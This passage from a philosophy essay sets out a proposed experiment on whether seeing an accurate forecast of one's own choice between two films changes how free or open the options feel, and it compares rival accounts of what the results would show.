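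A forecast could also act as a recommendation. A third group should therefore see a forecast of somebody else's choice, which draws attention to one film without predicting their own choice. Everyone would spend the same time considering both films and write down a reason for choosing each. This wouldn't guarantee that they were still undecided, but it would make them less likely to stop weighing the options as soon as they saw the forecast.

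Before choosing, participants would estimate how likely they were to pick each film, so that the researchers could check whether the forecast had changed their expectations. Because a single rating of "freedom" would mix different judgments together, participants would then answer separate questions about whether they might really pick either film, whether they would get whichever film they picked, whether the choice was up to them, how restricted they felt and how pleased they were with the options.

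The strong ignorance account predicts that the first group will be less inclined than the others to say they might pick either film, and that the difference will grow with the program's accuracy. On the Blums' view, the groups should not differ as long as everyone is still evaluating the films. If the first group felt more restricted but were just as inclined to say they might pick either film, they would probably be resenting the forecast. Some of them, like Major Hume's man with the porridge, would pick the other film to prove the forecast wrong. The researchers would have to record these choices rather than discard them, because a person who means to defy a forecast no longer expects it to come true.

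One could easily test whether the questions measure different things by having the same people choose between two good films and between two bad ones. If the defence is right, they should feel more pleased and perhaps less restricted when choosing between the good films, but be no more likely to say they might pick either one.

Researchers could not honestly offer a forecast that is never wrong. People who saw that the program was right 95% of the time could still regard the other film as a serious possibility, and on the modest ignorance account it should seem as open to them as ever. The experiment could therefore show whether options seem less open as people become surer of their choice, but not how open they would seem to someone with no doubt left, like Tamsin after her friend's forecast.
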